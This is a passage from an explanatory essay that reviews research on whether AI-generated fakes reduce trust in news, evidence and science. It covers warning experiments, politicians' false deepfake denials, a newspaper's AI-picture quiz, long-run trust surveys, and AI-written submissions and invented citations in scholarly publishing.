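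A change of degree can still cause a collapse. In the small model with H = T², raising a from 0.24 to 0.26 takes trust from 0.6 to zero. Habgood-Coote's case would be stronger if professional norms also kept honest photographers and reporters working through periods of public suspicion, because such committed sources would remove the tipping point.

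## Does awareness of AI fakes make people doubt what is true?

In the small model in which honest sources leave, a scandal could start a collapse by making people more suspicious than the facts justified. Public warnings about AI might do the same. Someone who has never come across a deepfake has probably still heard that anything can now be faked, and may begin to doubt genuine reports. Researchers have looked for this doubt by showing people warnings about AI, testing what happens when politicians call true stories fake, and reading customers' book reviews.

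### Doubt and discernment

A warning can make people believe fewer false items without making them better at telling true from false. Suppose people believe 70 percent of true news items and 40 percent of false ones. Their discernment, measured as the difference between the two rates, is 30 percentage points. The invented figures below compare a warning that makes them doubt everything with a lesson that teaches them to recognise fakes.

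| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment | Correct judgements if half the items are false | Correct judgements if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| After the warning | 55% | 25% | 30 points | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| After the lesson | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 72.5% | 70.3% |

In an experiment that showed people only false items, the warning would appear to work as well as the lesson, since both cut belief in false items from 40 to 25 percent. The warning would make no difference to accuracy if half the items were true. Its harm shows only when false items are rare, as they are in most people's news. If 5 in every 100 items are false, people wrongly reject 19 more true items for each false one that the warning helps them avoid.

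### What a two-minute warning does

In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested a warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a false news story about a court convicting Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about making a poem and a picture of a car built from potatoes. A control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

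People who had watched the disinformation video called more of the news fake, with no sign that their extra doubt was limited to the false items. Their odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times those of the control group, an increase in probability of roughly 4 percentage points. Whether an item really was fake made only slightly more difference, with odds 1.2 times as high for fake items as for genuine ones. Most of this group wrote that the video had scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". The potato video had a slightly smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

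Discernment did not improve. Tulin and colleagues measured it with an index called d′, which is 0 for someone who is only guessing. It averaged 0.12 in the control group, 0.14 in the disinformation group and 0.15 across all participants. Someone with a score of 0.15 and no leaning towards either answer would be right about 53 percent of the time. Participants had very little discernment to lose, so the experiment cannot rule out that such a video would reduce discernment in people who started with more.

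The evidence for increased doubt is also weaker than it first appears. The test that detected it treated about 7,200 answers as independent, even though each person gave eight of them and some people are habitually more suspicious than others. When the researchers gave each person a single score for the tendency to answer "fake", the groups differed in the expected direction, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who had never heard of generative AI were also more likely to call news fake than people who had. If awareness simply increased doubt, we would expect the opposite, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

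### Text and video

People seem to doubt pictures more than writing. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based scientific body, combined 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants in total. *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*, the Social Science Research Council's summary of the panel's report, reports that people in more recent studies find AI-written misinformation more accurate and credible than people did in earlier ones. They are also more sceptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two IPIE scientists, write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that people now often find false AI-written text more believable than truthful information.

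The result for text fits the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which participants seldom noticed when their partner made false claims. It also suggests that public awareness of AI fakes has not made people doubt everything, since they would then doubt text too.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka attribute the scepticism about images partly to crude fakes, such as pictures of people with seven fingers. People who learned to spot fakes by looking for extra fingers will have trouble with better ones. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-made video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

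The declining credibility of deepfakes could mean that people have become better at recognising them, or that they now doubt all video. Researchers would need the trend for genuine footage to tell which. The same problem affects IPIE's finding that explaining AI's errors to people in advance makes misinformation less credible to them, by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary; psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 small to medium.) Tulin's participants also believed fewer false items after a warning. Comparisons between older and newer studies could also mislead, because both the fakes and the participants changed.

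### The liar's dividend

People embarrassed by genuine evidence benefit when others doubt it. Because fakes exist, a guilty person can plausibly claim that a true story or a real recording is fake. The law scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured how much politicians benefit from falsely denying real reports, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants saw a real text or video report of a former politician making offensive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no reply from the politician, while others read a false denial that the researchers had written on the politician's behalf. One version of the denial appealed to how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed political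 opponents.

Both versions worked against text, raising support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. Blaming opponents worked best on members of the politician's own party, but it also raised support among members of the other party.

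The denials mostly failed against video. In four tests with video, Schiff and colleagues found only one gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents. That test took place just after the November 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Participants were also more familiar with deepfakes by then; only 8 percent had not heard of them, down from 22 percent in early 2021. If that familiarity explains the gain, denials should work better against video today, but one positive result in four is too little to tell.

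It is unclear how much of this benefit depends on people's awareness of fakes. In the third experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before AI, so part of the liar's dividend may be what they have always gained by lying. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also have become more effective now that people know about fakes, a possibility their experiment could not test.

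The researchers had expected the denials to reduce trust in the media as well. Compared with silence, the denials did not detectably change that trust, although only 23 to 33 percent of people who saw no reply said they trusted the media. Compared with an apology, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation and 0.09 lower after a plain denial. Apologies may have raised trust, since a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists were right.

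Fact-checking may cancel the benefit of a denial. In the second experiment, participants who read the denial followed by a statement rejecting it supported the politician about as much as those who saw no reply. However, the denial alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison, so there was little benefit to cancel.

### A newer test with video

Schiff and colleagues finished their experiments before realistic AI video became common. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a later test of the same question, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two US state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake, both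 written by the researchers.

The false claim worked much better than the apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. Those who heard the deepfake claim were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. Trust in the media was about the same in both groups.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they use different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared denying it with apologizing, which confirms the allegation. Admitting to being drunk at work presumably damages a politician's reputation whatever people think of the video. There is some evidence of this in the experiment, where a statistical analysis traced only 0.20 points of denial's 1.22-point advantage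 over apology in leadership ratings to greater suspicion of the video.

Participants seem to have doubted the footage even after reading an apology in which the politician accepted that it was authentic. For one of the two politicians, they rated the video 4.1 on a scale where 1 meant no manipulation, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulation. However, the researchers had explained what deepfakes are immediately before asking, which may have prompted the doubt.

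All the footage in these experiments was real, so better video generators can change such results only by changing what people think can be faked. Results from 2022 or early 2024 may already understate how readily people would now believe a claim that real footage is a deepfake.

### Denials outside the laboratory

Public figures do use this defence. In September 2025 a video circulated of someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House. A White House official gave TIME a statement implying that the video was real, but a few hours later Donald Trump told reporters it was "probably AI-generated" (Bennett, 2025). Trump argued that the windows do not open. He also said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Newsday, 2025). The forensics expert Hany Farid examined the video and found that its shadows were physically consistent and that the flags moved without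 the usual signs of AI (Newser, *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window*).

That denial was easy to check because it concerned one video. In October 2026, after riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026) objects in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not identify the images. He may well have been right, since real and fabricated pictures can circulate together. But nobody can check a claim that doesn't identify any images, and people can apply it to any picture they don't want to believe.

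Genuine footage can attract suspicion long after it first appears. In September 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories confirmed that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians was real. The footage came from a podcast broadcast in the summer of 2025, and six AI-detection tools found no sign that AI had generated it (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026). Such checks take work even when the answer is simple, and they are part of what Ferrara calls the epistemic tax.

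These cases show that people make such claims and that fact-checkers sometimes have to answer them. They don't show how often a false denial succeeds, because one that everybody believed would be recorded as a true denial of a fake.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Asking people whether a news item is fake may itself make them suspicious. Customer reviews avoid this problem because nobody prompts the reviewers to think about AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories and used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book.

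Suspicion was a prominent theme in 38 of the reviews, or 4.4 percent. It was prominent in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, or 35 percent, compared with about 3 percent of reviews in the other seven categories combined. Gardening had the highest rate of those seven, at 5.7 percent, and reviewers there complained of AI-made pictures and authors who did not seem to exist, among other things.

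Some of this suspicion is probably deserved. For a few self-published books on generative AI, several reviewers independently gave specific evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text. But other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. People write that way too, so this kind of accusation is the greater risk to human authors. Readers are also often poor judges. Dibia cites six experiments in which people distinguished AI-written self-descriptions from human ones only 50 to 52 percent of the time, although people who use language models daily for writing do much better. Older books can help measure false accusations, because anyone who suspects ChatGPT of writing a book published before its release must be wrong.

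These reviews give little sign that suspicion alone would drive out honest authors, the way owners of good cars leave Akerlof's market. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviewers thought AI had written it. Dibia also cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels, which found that books with substantial AI-written text were taking top sales ranks from books without any. Human authors who lose sales this way might give up even if readers never became suspicious.

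Dibia's sample overrepresents harsh reviews and those that other customers found helpful, so it shows the most visible criticism rather than what the average reader thinks. Dibia collected the reviews in about a week in early 2026. A later study could repeat the method to see whether suspicion is spreading to more kinds of books.

### Does the doubt last or grow?

The experiments by Tulin, Schiff, Grohmann and their colleagues found doubt, but they questioned people soon after a brief exposure, so they could not show whether distrust lasts or causes more distrust. A small shift after a two-minute video may well fade, as the much larger shifts in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly did.

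However, warnings about AI are frequent, and repetition might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Tulin and colleagues suggest that earlier warnings had already made even their control group inclined to answer "fake", but that group's inclination was too small to distinguish from zero.

Grohmann and colleagues found that people who thought the genuine video was manipulated also tended to trust the media less, with a correlation of −0.20. This is the closest thing to a sign of feedback. Suspecting the video may have reduced their trust, or having little trust may have made them more likely to suspect the video. If both happened, suspicion and distrust would reinforce each other.

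The loop would be weak, even if the effect in each direction were as strong as the whole correlation. If trust in the media fell by one standard deviation, suspicion of the video would rise by 0.2 standard deviations. That would lower trust by another 0.04, and the next round would lower it by less than 0.002, for a total fall of about 1.04. A loop of this strength could not cause a collapse, though the effects of many doubtful videos might add up in a way that a test with one video cannot detect.

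False denials might also become less effective as they become more common. Suppose that an innocent politician always calls a damaging story fake and a guilty one does so half the time. A denial should then halve the odds of guilt, lowering the probability from 0.8 to 0.67, for example. If every guilty politician learns to deny such stories too, a denial is no longer evidence of innocence, and the probability should stay at 0.8. The liar's dividend would disappear, and an innocent politician could no longer clear her name by telling the truth.

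Voters may not reason this way. In three of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, denials raised support for the politician without measurably reducing belief in the scandal. Belief fell only in the fifth experiment, from 44 percent to about 36, where participants were asked more clearly whether the politician had really made the remark. People who reward a politician for fighting back could keep doing so after they stop believing the denials.

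A study could detect self-reinforcing distrust by following the same people for months and recording what they read. It would need to show that people whose trust fell after a warning or a false denial turned to less accurate news, then lost more trust without any further warning. If they turned to more reliable sources instead, their initial doubt would leave them better informed.

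## Do people abandon trusted news sources or turn to them?

The best evidence on where readers go when they start to doubt the news comes from a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quiz about AI-made pictures slightly lowered readers' trust in the news, including that newspaper. But these readers also visited its website more often and cancelled fewer subscriptions.

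### A quiz that almost everyone failed

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper emailed its subscribers and showed a pop-up window to 1 percent of its website's visitors, inviting them to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers. About half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to pick the AI-generated picture in each pair. The rest, the control group, saw three pairs of genuine pictures and had to name the countries shown.

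Participants in the AI group got 28 percent of their quiz answers right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing at random among the four options (left, right, both or neither). More than a third got every question wrong, and only about 2 percent got all three right. In the control group, 88 percent of answers were correct. Participants in the AI group therefore had direct experience of failing to spot fakes, whereas those in the experiment by Tulin and colleagues had only watched a video about how fakes are made.

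Everyone then answered questions about misinformation and trust. The researchers could link the answers of about 6,000 people to records of their website visits and subscriptions. These records are useful because people who say they distrust a newspaper may keep reading it.

### Less trust, more visits

The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. That was only 0.22 points on a scale of 0 to 6, but the control group's average was already about 5.5. Participants also rated their trust in six sources from 0 to 3, and trust in all six fell.

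| Source | Average trust in the control group (0 to 3) | Change after the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

These changes are small. The fall in trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was equivalent to about one participant in 50 lowering their rating by one step. Campante and colleagues put the overall fall at 0.05 standard deviations, and at 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper (2025). The two figures may describe the same result measured in different ways. Ratings of the individual sources fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, while the average of all six ratings fell by about 0.09 of its own standard deviation.

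In the three days after the quiz, people in the AI group visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often than the control group, relative to their earlier habits, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The increase then shrank, and from the sixth day on it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Five months after the quiz, people in the AI group were also more likely to still be subscribers, by 1.1 percentage points in the researchers' summary and 1.2 in their detailed results. The figures imply that roughly 4.1 percent of the control group and 2.9 percent of the AI group cancelled, so the AI group's cancellation rate was almost a third lower. The difference amounts to fewer than 40 people in this sample, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points. Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

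The gap in subscriptions kept growing, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five, which is puzzling because the extra visits had faded within weeks. Perhaps subscribers who were thinking of cancelling remembered the quiz, or a few more visits strengthened a habit. Chance may also have exaggerated the gap. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, which has an interest in the result, so repeating the study at an outlet with no stake in it would be useful.

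The researchers ran a follow-up survey in February 2026 with a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. The estimate for concern is precise enough to rule out a lasting rise as large as the original one, so unless the samples differed in some important way, the worry had mostly faded. The survey is much weaker evidence about trust in the newspaper, because almost everybody gave the highest possible rating (the average was 2.997 out of 3).

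### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their result with a model in which readers want accurate information. Demand for an outlet falls as the variance of its reports rises, where variance is the average squared size of its errors. AI fakes can fool any newsroom, so they raise every outlet's variance. The increase is generally Δ, but it is only αΔ, with α between 0 and 1, for an outlet that is good at checking material. Readers have reason to trust this outlet less, because it makes more errors, but they may still rely on it more, because the alternatives have worsened more.

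Suppose, for example, that a reader relies on a newspaper whose errors have a variance of 1 and a social media feed whose errors have a variance of 4. If the errors are independent, she gets the most accurate picture by weighting each source in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. The newspaper then gets 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80 percent, of the weight. Now suppose that fakes arrive, with Δ = 4.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
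|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Fakes affect both equally (α = 1) | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Newspaper keeps out 90% of the added error (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

If the newspaper is no better at checking than the feed, it loses much of its advantage, so the reader has less reason to prefer it. If it keeps out most of the added errors, she relies on it more, even though it is less accurate than before.

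In this example, the newspaper gains only if α is below 1/4, which means it has to keep out more than three quarters of the added error. In general, α must be smaller than the newspaper's original variance divided by the feed's. A newspaper that was already very accurate therefore has to be very good at spotting fakes, because the same amount of added error does proportionally more damage to a more accurate source.

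In this model, unlike the small model of honest sources leaving, readers can tell outlets apart. Extra demand would then reward the honest ones and give them a reason to stay. Campante and colleagues also consider the case where outlets choose how much to spend on checking. Better outlets spend more, and can charge higher prices and still sell more. The experiment doesn't support the prediction about prices, since the quiz had no detectable effect on how much people said they would pay.

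The trust ratings also don't clearly show that trust in the alternatives fell faster. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell less than trust in Bild or Instagram, but by almost exactly as much as trust in TikTok. The comparison with TikTok is difficult because its rating was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

The hypothetical reader also divides a fixed amount of attention between two sources, whereas real people can give up on news altogether. For someone choosing between a newspaper and nothing, a less accurate newspaper is less worth reading. This matters because interest in news is falling, according to *'Unsettled Time'* (2026), the Global Investigative Journalism Network's summary of the latest Digital News Report, an annual international survey.

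### Would other readers do the same?

Ninety-four percent of the people who took the quiz already subscribed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which has a strong reputation for investigations such as the Panama Papers. Because nearly all of them had a trusted news source to turn to, the experiment cannot show what people do when they have none.

Even among these readers, only the habitual ones seem to have visited the newspaper more often. The heaviest readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day, made about 0.26 extra daily visits in the five days after the quiz. The lightest, who visited about once every three days, made no more visits than before. Both groups became equally worried about misinformation, so worry alone does not explain the extra visits.

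Another difficulty is that the newspaper itself ran the quiz. Participants learned that fakes are hard to recognise, but they also saw the newspaper take the problem seriously and try to help. Either could explain their behaviour, and someone who heard the same warning from a politician or a stranger might react differently. The researchers also tested whether the AI quiz was just more entertaining. The results hardly changed when they left out visits to the newspaper's other surveys, and participants did not start reading more articles about AI. Those who usually showed little interest in politics read more about politics and the economy, while sports reading stayed the same.

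The researchers tracked visits only to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, so they could not tell whether its readers spent less time on social media or just more time reading news. Only the first would mean that doubt moved people from less reliable sources to a more reliable one.

Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, sets out the opposite expectation, that people who see misinformation in the mainstream news will trust it less and move to alternative channels. This is compatible with the German result if people respond to where they think the fakes are. Readers who think fakes are flooding the internet have a reason to turn to a newspaper that checks its pictures, while those who think newspapers publish fakes themselves have a reason to leave. The same warning could send some people towards the mainstream press and others away from it, widening an existing division.

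A larger experiment at the same newspaper may settle some of this. Campante and colleagues registered it as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) and ran it in September and October 2025. They planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One would get an article and quiz on recognising deepfake videos, another an unrelated article, and the third no email. Comparing the last two groups should show how much of any effect comes from hearing from the newspaper. But all the participants would again be subscribers, and the registry entry gives no results.

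### How much of the decline came before generative AI?

Most of the long decline in trust in news happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nielsen, in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI*, a page of posts on AI and the media, summarises survey data that he and Richard Fletcher collected from 115 countries over almost half a century. On average, trust was already declining in the 1980s, and it fell faster as digital technologies became common. In the United States, an extreme case, the share of people who trusted the news fell from about 70 percent in the 1970s to a little over 30 percent by around 2020. Trust was much lower to begin with in most other countries. Even in the 1980s, fewer than half of people worldwide trusted the news.

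The American average also hides a split between the parties. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Media Mistrust Has Been Growing for Decades* cites Gallup polls showing that Democrats and Republicans trusted the media about equally in 1973. Fifty years later, most Democrats still trusted the media, but only about one in nine Republicans did. This looks more like polarization than general disbelief. It also suggests that the German experiment can predict little about people who have already stopped trusting the mainstream press.

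| Group | Earlier trust in news | Later trust in news |
|---|---|---|
| US Democrats | 74% (1973) | 58% (2023) |
| US Republicans | 68% (1973) | 11% (2023) |
| Digital News Report, all markets | 38% (2020) | 37% (2026) |
| Finland | 56% (2020) | 67% (2025) |
| Denmark | 46% (2020) | 56% (2025) |

The American figures come from a different question than the others, so only changes within a row are comparable. The overall figure for 2020 comes from *What we think we know and what we want to know*, by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford and publishes the Digital News Report. In 2020 the institute was already reporting falls of ten points or more in Brazil and the United Kingdom. The figure for 2026 comes from Press Gazette (2026), a trade publication for journalists, and the Nordic figures come from *Is global trust in news really declining?*, an article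 in The Citizen, a South African newspaper.

None of these figures shows an abrupt change after generative AI arrived. The overall figure in the Digital News Report was only one point lower in 2026 than in 2020, although the two surveys may not cover the same countries. The Citizen reports that all three global surveys it examined showed stable or rising trust from 2020 to 2025, and that one of them, by the public relations firm Edelman, reached its highest level ever in 2025. If that is right, the 37 percent in 2026 probably reflects a recent fall. The fall is far from a collapse, and one year is too little to show whether AI contributed, but a few more years like it would be harder to dismiss.

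The lack of a break in the survey trend only weakly suggests that trust will hold in the future. In the small model in which honest sources leave, trust can look healthy until shortly before it collapses. A survey question about "the news" in general could also miss a collapse confined to one kind of source, such as unknown websites or amateur video. The surveys are better evidence about the past. They are evidence against the idea that AI fakes have already caused a general loss of trust, and against blaming AI for a decline that started decades earlier.

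### Changing sources can lower average trust

Technology may also reduce trust by changing where people get their news. In *The Link Between Changing News Use and Trust* (2024), Fletcher and colleagues compared 46 countries between 2015 and 2023. Trust fell in just over half of them, and it fell more where people watched less television news or got more of their news from social media. Fletcher told Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, that the data could not show whether news habits or trust changed first. He thought it was probably "a bit of both", with new habits reducing trust and people who lose trust changing their habits.

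If he is right, the two would reinforce each other, although neither requires anyone to encounter a fake. Some of the fall in trust could also come from people changing where they get their news. Suppose people trust 60 percent of what they read in newspapers and 20 percent of what they see on social media. If they get four fifths of their news from newspapers and the rest from social media, they trust 52 percent of it overall. If the newspaper share drops to half, they trust only 40 percent, even though they trust each source as much as before. GIJN expects overall trust to keep falling because people are getting more of their news from social media and chatbots.

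Surveys that asked about specific sources could distinguish such a shift from growing suspicion, which would lower trust in a newspaper even among people who still read it.

Other figures suggest that the public does not doubt everything involving AI. Nielsen, Simon and Fletcher asked people in nine countries whether AI use by various groups would make society better or worse. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 25 percentage points for politicians and political parties, and they also outnumbered optimists for the news media. But optimists outnumbered pessimists for science, health care, banks and AI companies. People who disbelieved everything would be unlikely to make such distinctions.

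### Leaving for convenience

People can also leave a trusted source without losing trust in it, because something else is easier to use. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarizes findings from a survey by Nielsen, Simon and Fletcher, part of the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. In six of the countries surveyed, 38 percent of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11 percent in 2024. Only 9 percent had used it for news. When asked why they use AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, and just 21 percent said it gives them more reliable information than other sources.

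Chatbots also give people a new place to check a claim they doubt. Eighteen percent had used AI in the past week to answer factual questions, and across all nine countries, 75 percent of those users trusted the answers. But Press Gazette reports that only a fifth of people worldwide trust chatbots' answers, while 37 percent trust the news. People who already trust chatbots are presumably more likely to use them, so the high figure among users does not show that using a chatbot creates trust.

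People who use AI for information told the researchers that they have cut back on news sites, and even more on search engines. This is a problem for newspapers even if readers continue to trust them. Nielsen reports that in one period late in the year, Google sent about 6 billion visits to a network of 2,576 news sites, while ChatGPT sent 4.6 million. A newspaper whose reporting is behind a chatbot's answer may get neither a visit nor a payment.

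Many publishers have responded by blocking AI companies' programs. Nielsen cites a finding that 79 percent of top news sites block those that collect text for training AI, and 71 percent block those that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Public relations firms, by contrast, try to make their material easy for chatbots to find, because their clients pay to spread a message. Nielsen warns that chatbots may come to rely on this material and on cheap articles written for chatbots, and compares this to Akerlof's market for lemons. Here, honest sources would withdraw because they were not paid, even if readers still believed them.

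## Is AI-generated research eroding trust in science?

Science depends on scientists trusting one another's papers and on the public trusting scientists. Either kind of trust can fail without the other. For example, researchers could lose faith in a journal that few outsiders have heard of, or the public could turn against a field whose members still rely on each other's data. AI has visibly strained the system that scientists use to vet one another's work, but there is little evidence yet about its effect on public trust.

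### When papers become cheap to write

To decide what to publish, journals use peer review: an editor asks other researchers, usually unpaid, to assess a manuscript. Reviewers rarely repeat the work, so they rely on reading the paper. Until recently, a competent paper was a sign that somebody had spent weeks on it. Economists and biologists call this a costly signal, which is credible because it is hard to fake.

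DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) collects examples of how a paper's text has become a less reliable sign of sound research. Computer scientist Raphael Wimmer used an AI writing tool from OpenAI to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never performed. Paul Ginsparg co-founded arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. He says its volunteer moderators can no longer judge a paper's merit by how well it engages with the relevant literature.

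The work of writing a paper also discouraged people from submitting weak ones. Suppose a publication is worth 100 days of work to an author. If a paper takes 50 days to write, it is worth writing only if its chance of acceptance is above 50 percent. If AI cuts the work to 5 days, the chance only has to be above 5 percent. Reviewers' work has not fallen by a similar amount, except in unusual cases such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

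### More submissions at one journal

The most detailed figures come from the management journal *Organization Science*. In *More Versus Better*, an editorial by the journal's AI task force, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They report that submissions have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, and attribute nearly all of the rise to papers with AI-generated writing. But the 42 percent compares January 2022 to November 2023 with the same months two years later, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so about half of the "before" period came after its release.

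The task force used Pangram, a commercial program trained on human and AI text, to estimate what percentage of each text appears to be AI-written. An independent evaluation found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts. The task force mostly scored abstracts, and checked 230 full manuscripts to confirm that the abstract was a reasonable guide to the whole paper on average. Nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human.

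The table shows what happened to papers that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors invited authors to revise about 1 in 32 manuscripts in the highest band, compared with about 1 in 8 in the lowest.

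Papers with high AI scores were also harder to read. The average abstract's score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. The formula measures difficulty rather than quality, and AI-written abstracts were better by some other measures, as they hedged less and were more specific. But papers with more AI writing were more likely to be rejected even when their readability was the same.

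These correlations do not show that AI makes papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Authors whose papers were already likely to be rejected may use AI more. Part of the link reflects where authors work, since teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language had much higher rejection rates and tended to use more AI.

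The detector also checks only wording, so it cannot detect whether AI ran the analysis or suggested the idea, and it misses AI prose that people have thoroughly rewritten. The task force used AI to outline and phrase its own editorial, which scored 8.8 percent. The table is therefore most informative about authors who leave AI prose largely unchanged.

Alternatively, editors may have recognised AI prose and distrusted it. The task force thinks this unlikely, but has no direct evidence of what editors noticed. The comparison within authors gives the task force's view some support. If editors had penalised AI prose as such, they should have rejected an author's AI-heavy papers more often than her other ones, and the comparison did not detect this. However, it may have included too few papers to detect a modest penalty.

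Career incentives seem to matter too. The task force identified 48 business schools that had published more in prestigious journals after a well-known ranking began counting such papers in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the first group increased its submissions by about one paper a year more than the second, and the extra papers all had AI scores above 15 percent. The calculation about acceptance chances would predict this, since those who gain most from each publication should be most tempted to submit more when writing takes less effort.

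### Reviewers use AI as well

More than 30 percent of recent reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. The company behind the AI detector Pangram analysed about 70,000 reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference. It classified 21 percent as fully AI-generated and over half as involving some AI, according to figures quoted on DSHR's Blog. Only 9 percent of the papers were more than half AI-written, so reviewers seem to have used AI for more of their writing than authors did. The company benefits from attention to such figures because it sells the detector, but the papers and reviews are public, so others can test the results.

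Editors ask several reviewers to get independent opinions, but the opinions are no longer independent if the reviewers give the paper to the same chatbot. Gartenberg and colleagues found some sign of this. Heavily AI-written reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human ones, and among reviews of the same manuscript, those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data.

They found no evidence that AI-written reviews changed which papers the journal rejected. Editors may have ignored these reviews and relied on the human reviewers or their own judgement. To cope, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all the papers the journal has published still score as human-written.

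### References to papers that do not exist

Scientific papers support their claims by citing other papers, and language models sometimes invent the papers they cite. An invented reference is false evidence, because readers will think the study exists. Invented references are also easier to count than most false evidence, and two large audits have tried to count them.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program compared each reference with the record it pointed to, then searched four databases for the titles that did not match. The search found 4,046 references to nonexistent papers, spread across 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one such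 reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four collections of papers. Some real works are always missing from databases, so they used the pre-ChatGPT share of titles they could not find as a baseline and attributed any later excess to AI. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, without trying to determine which ones were invented.

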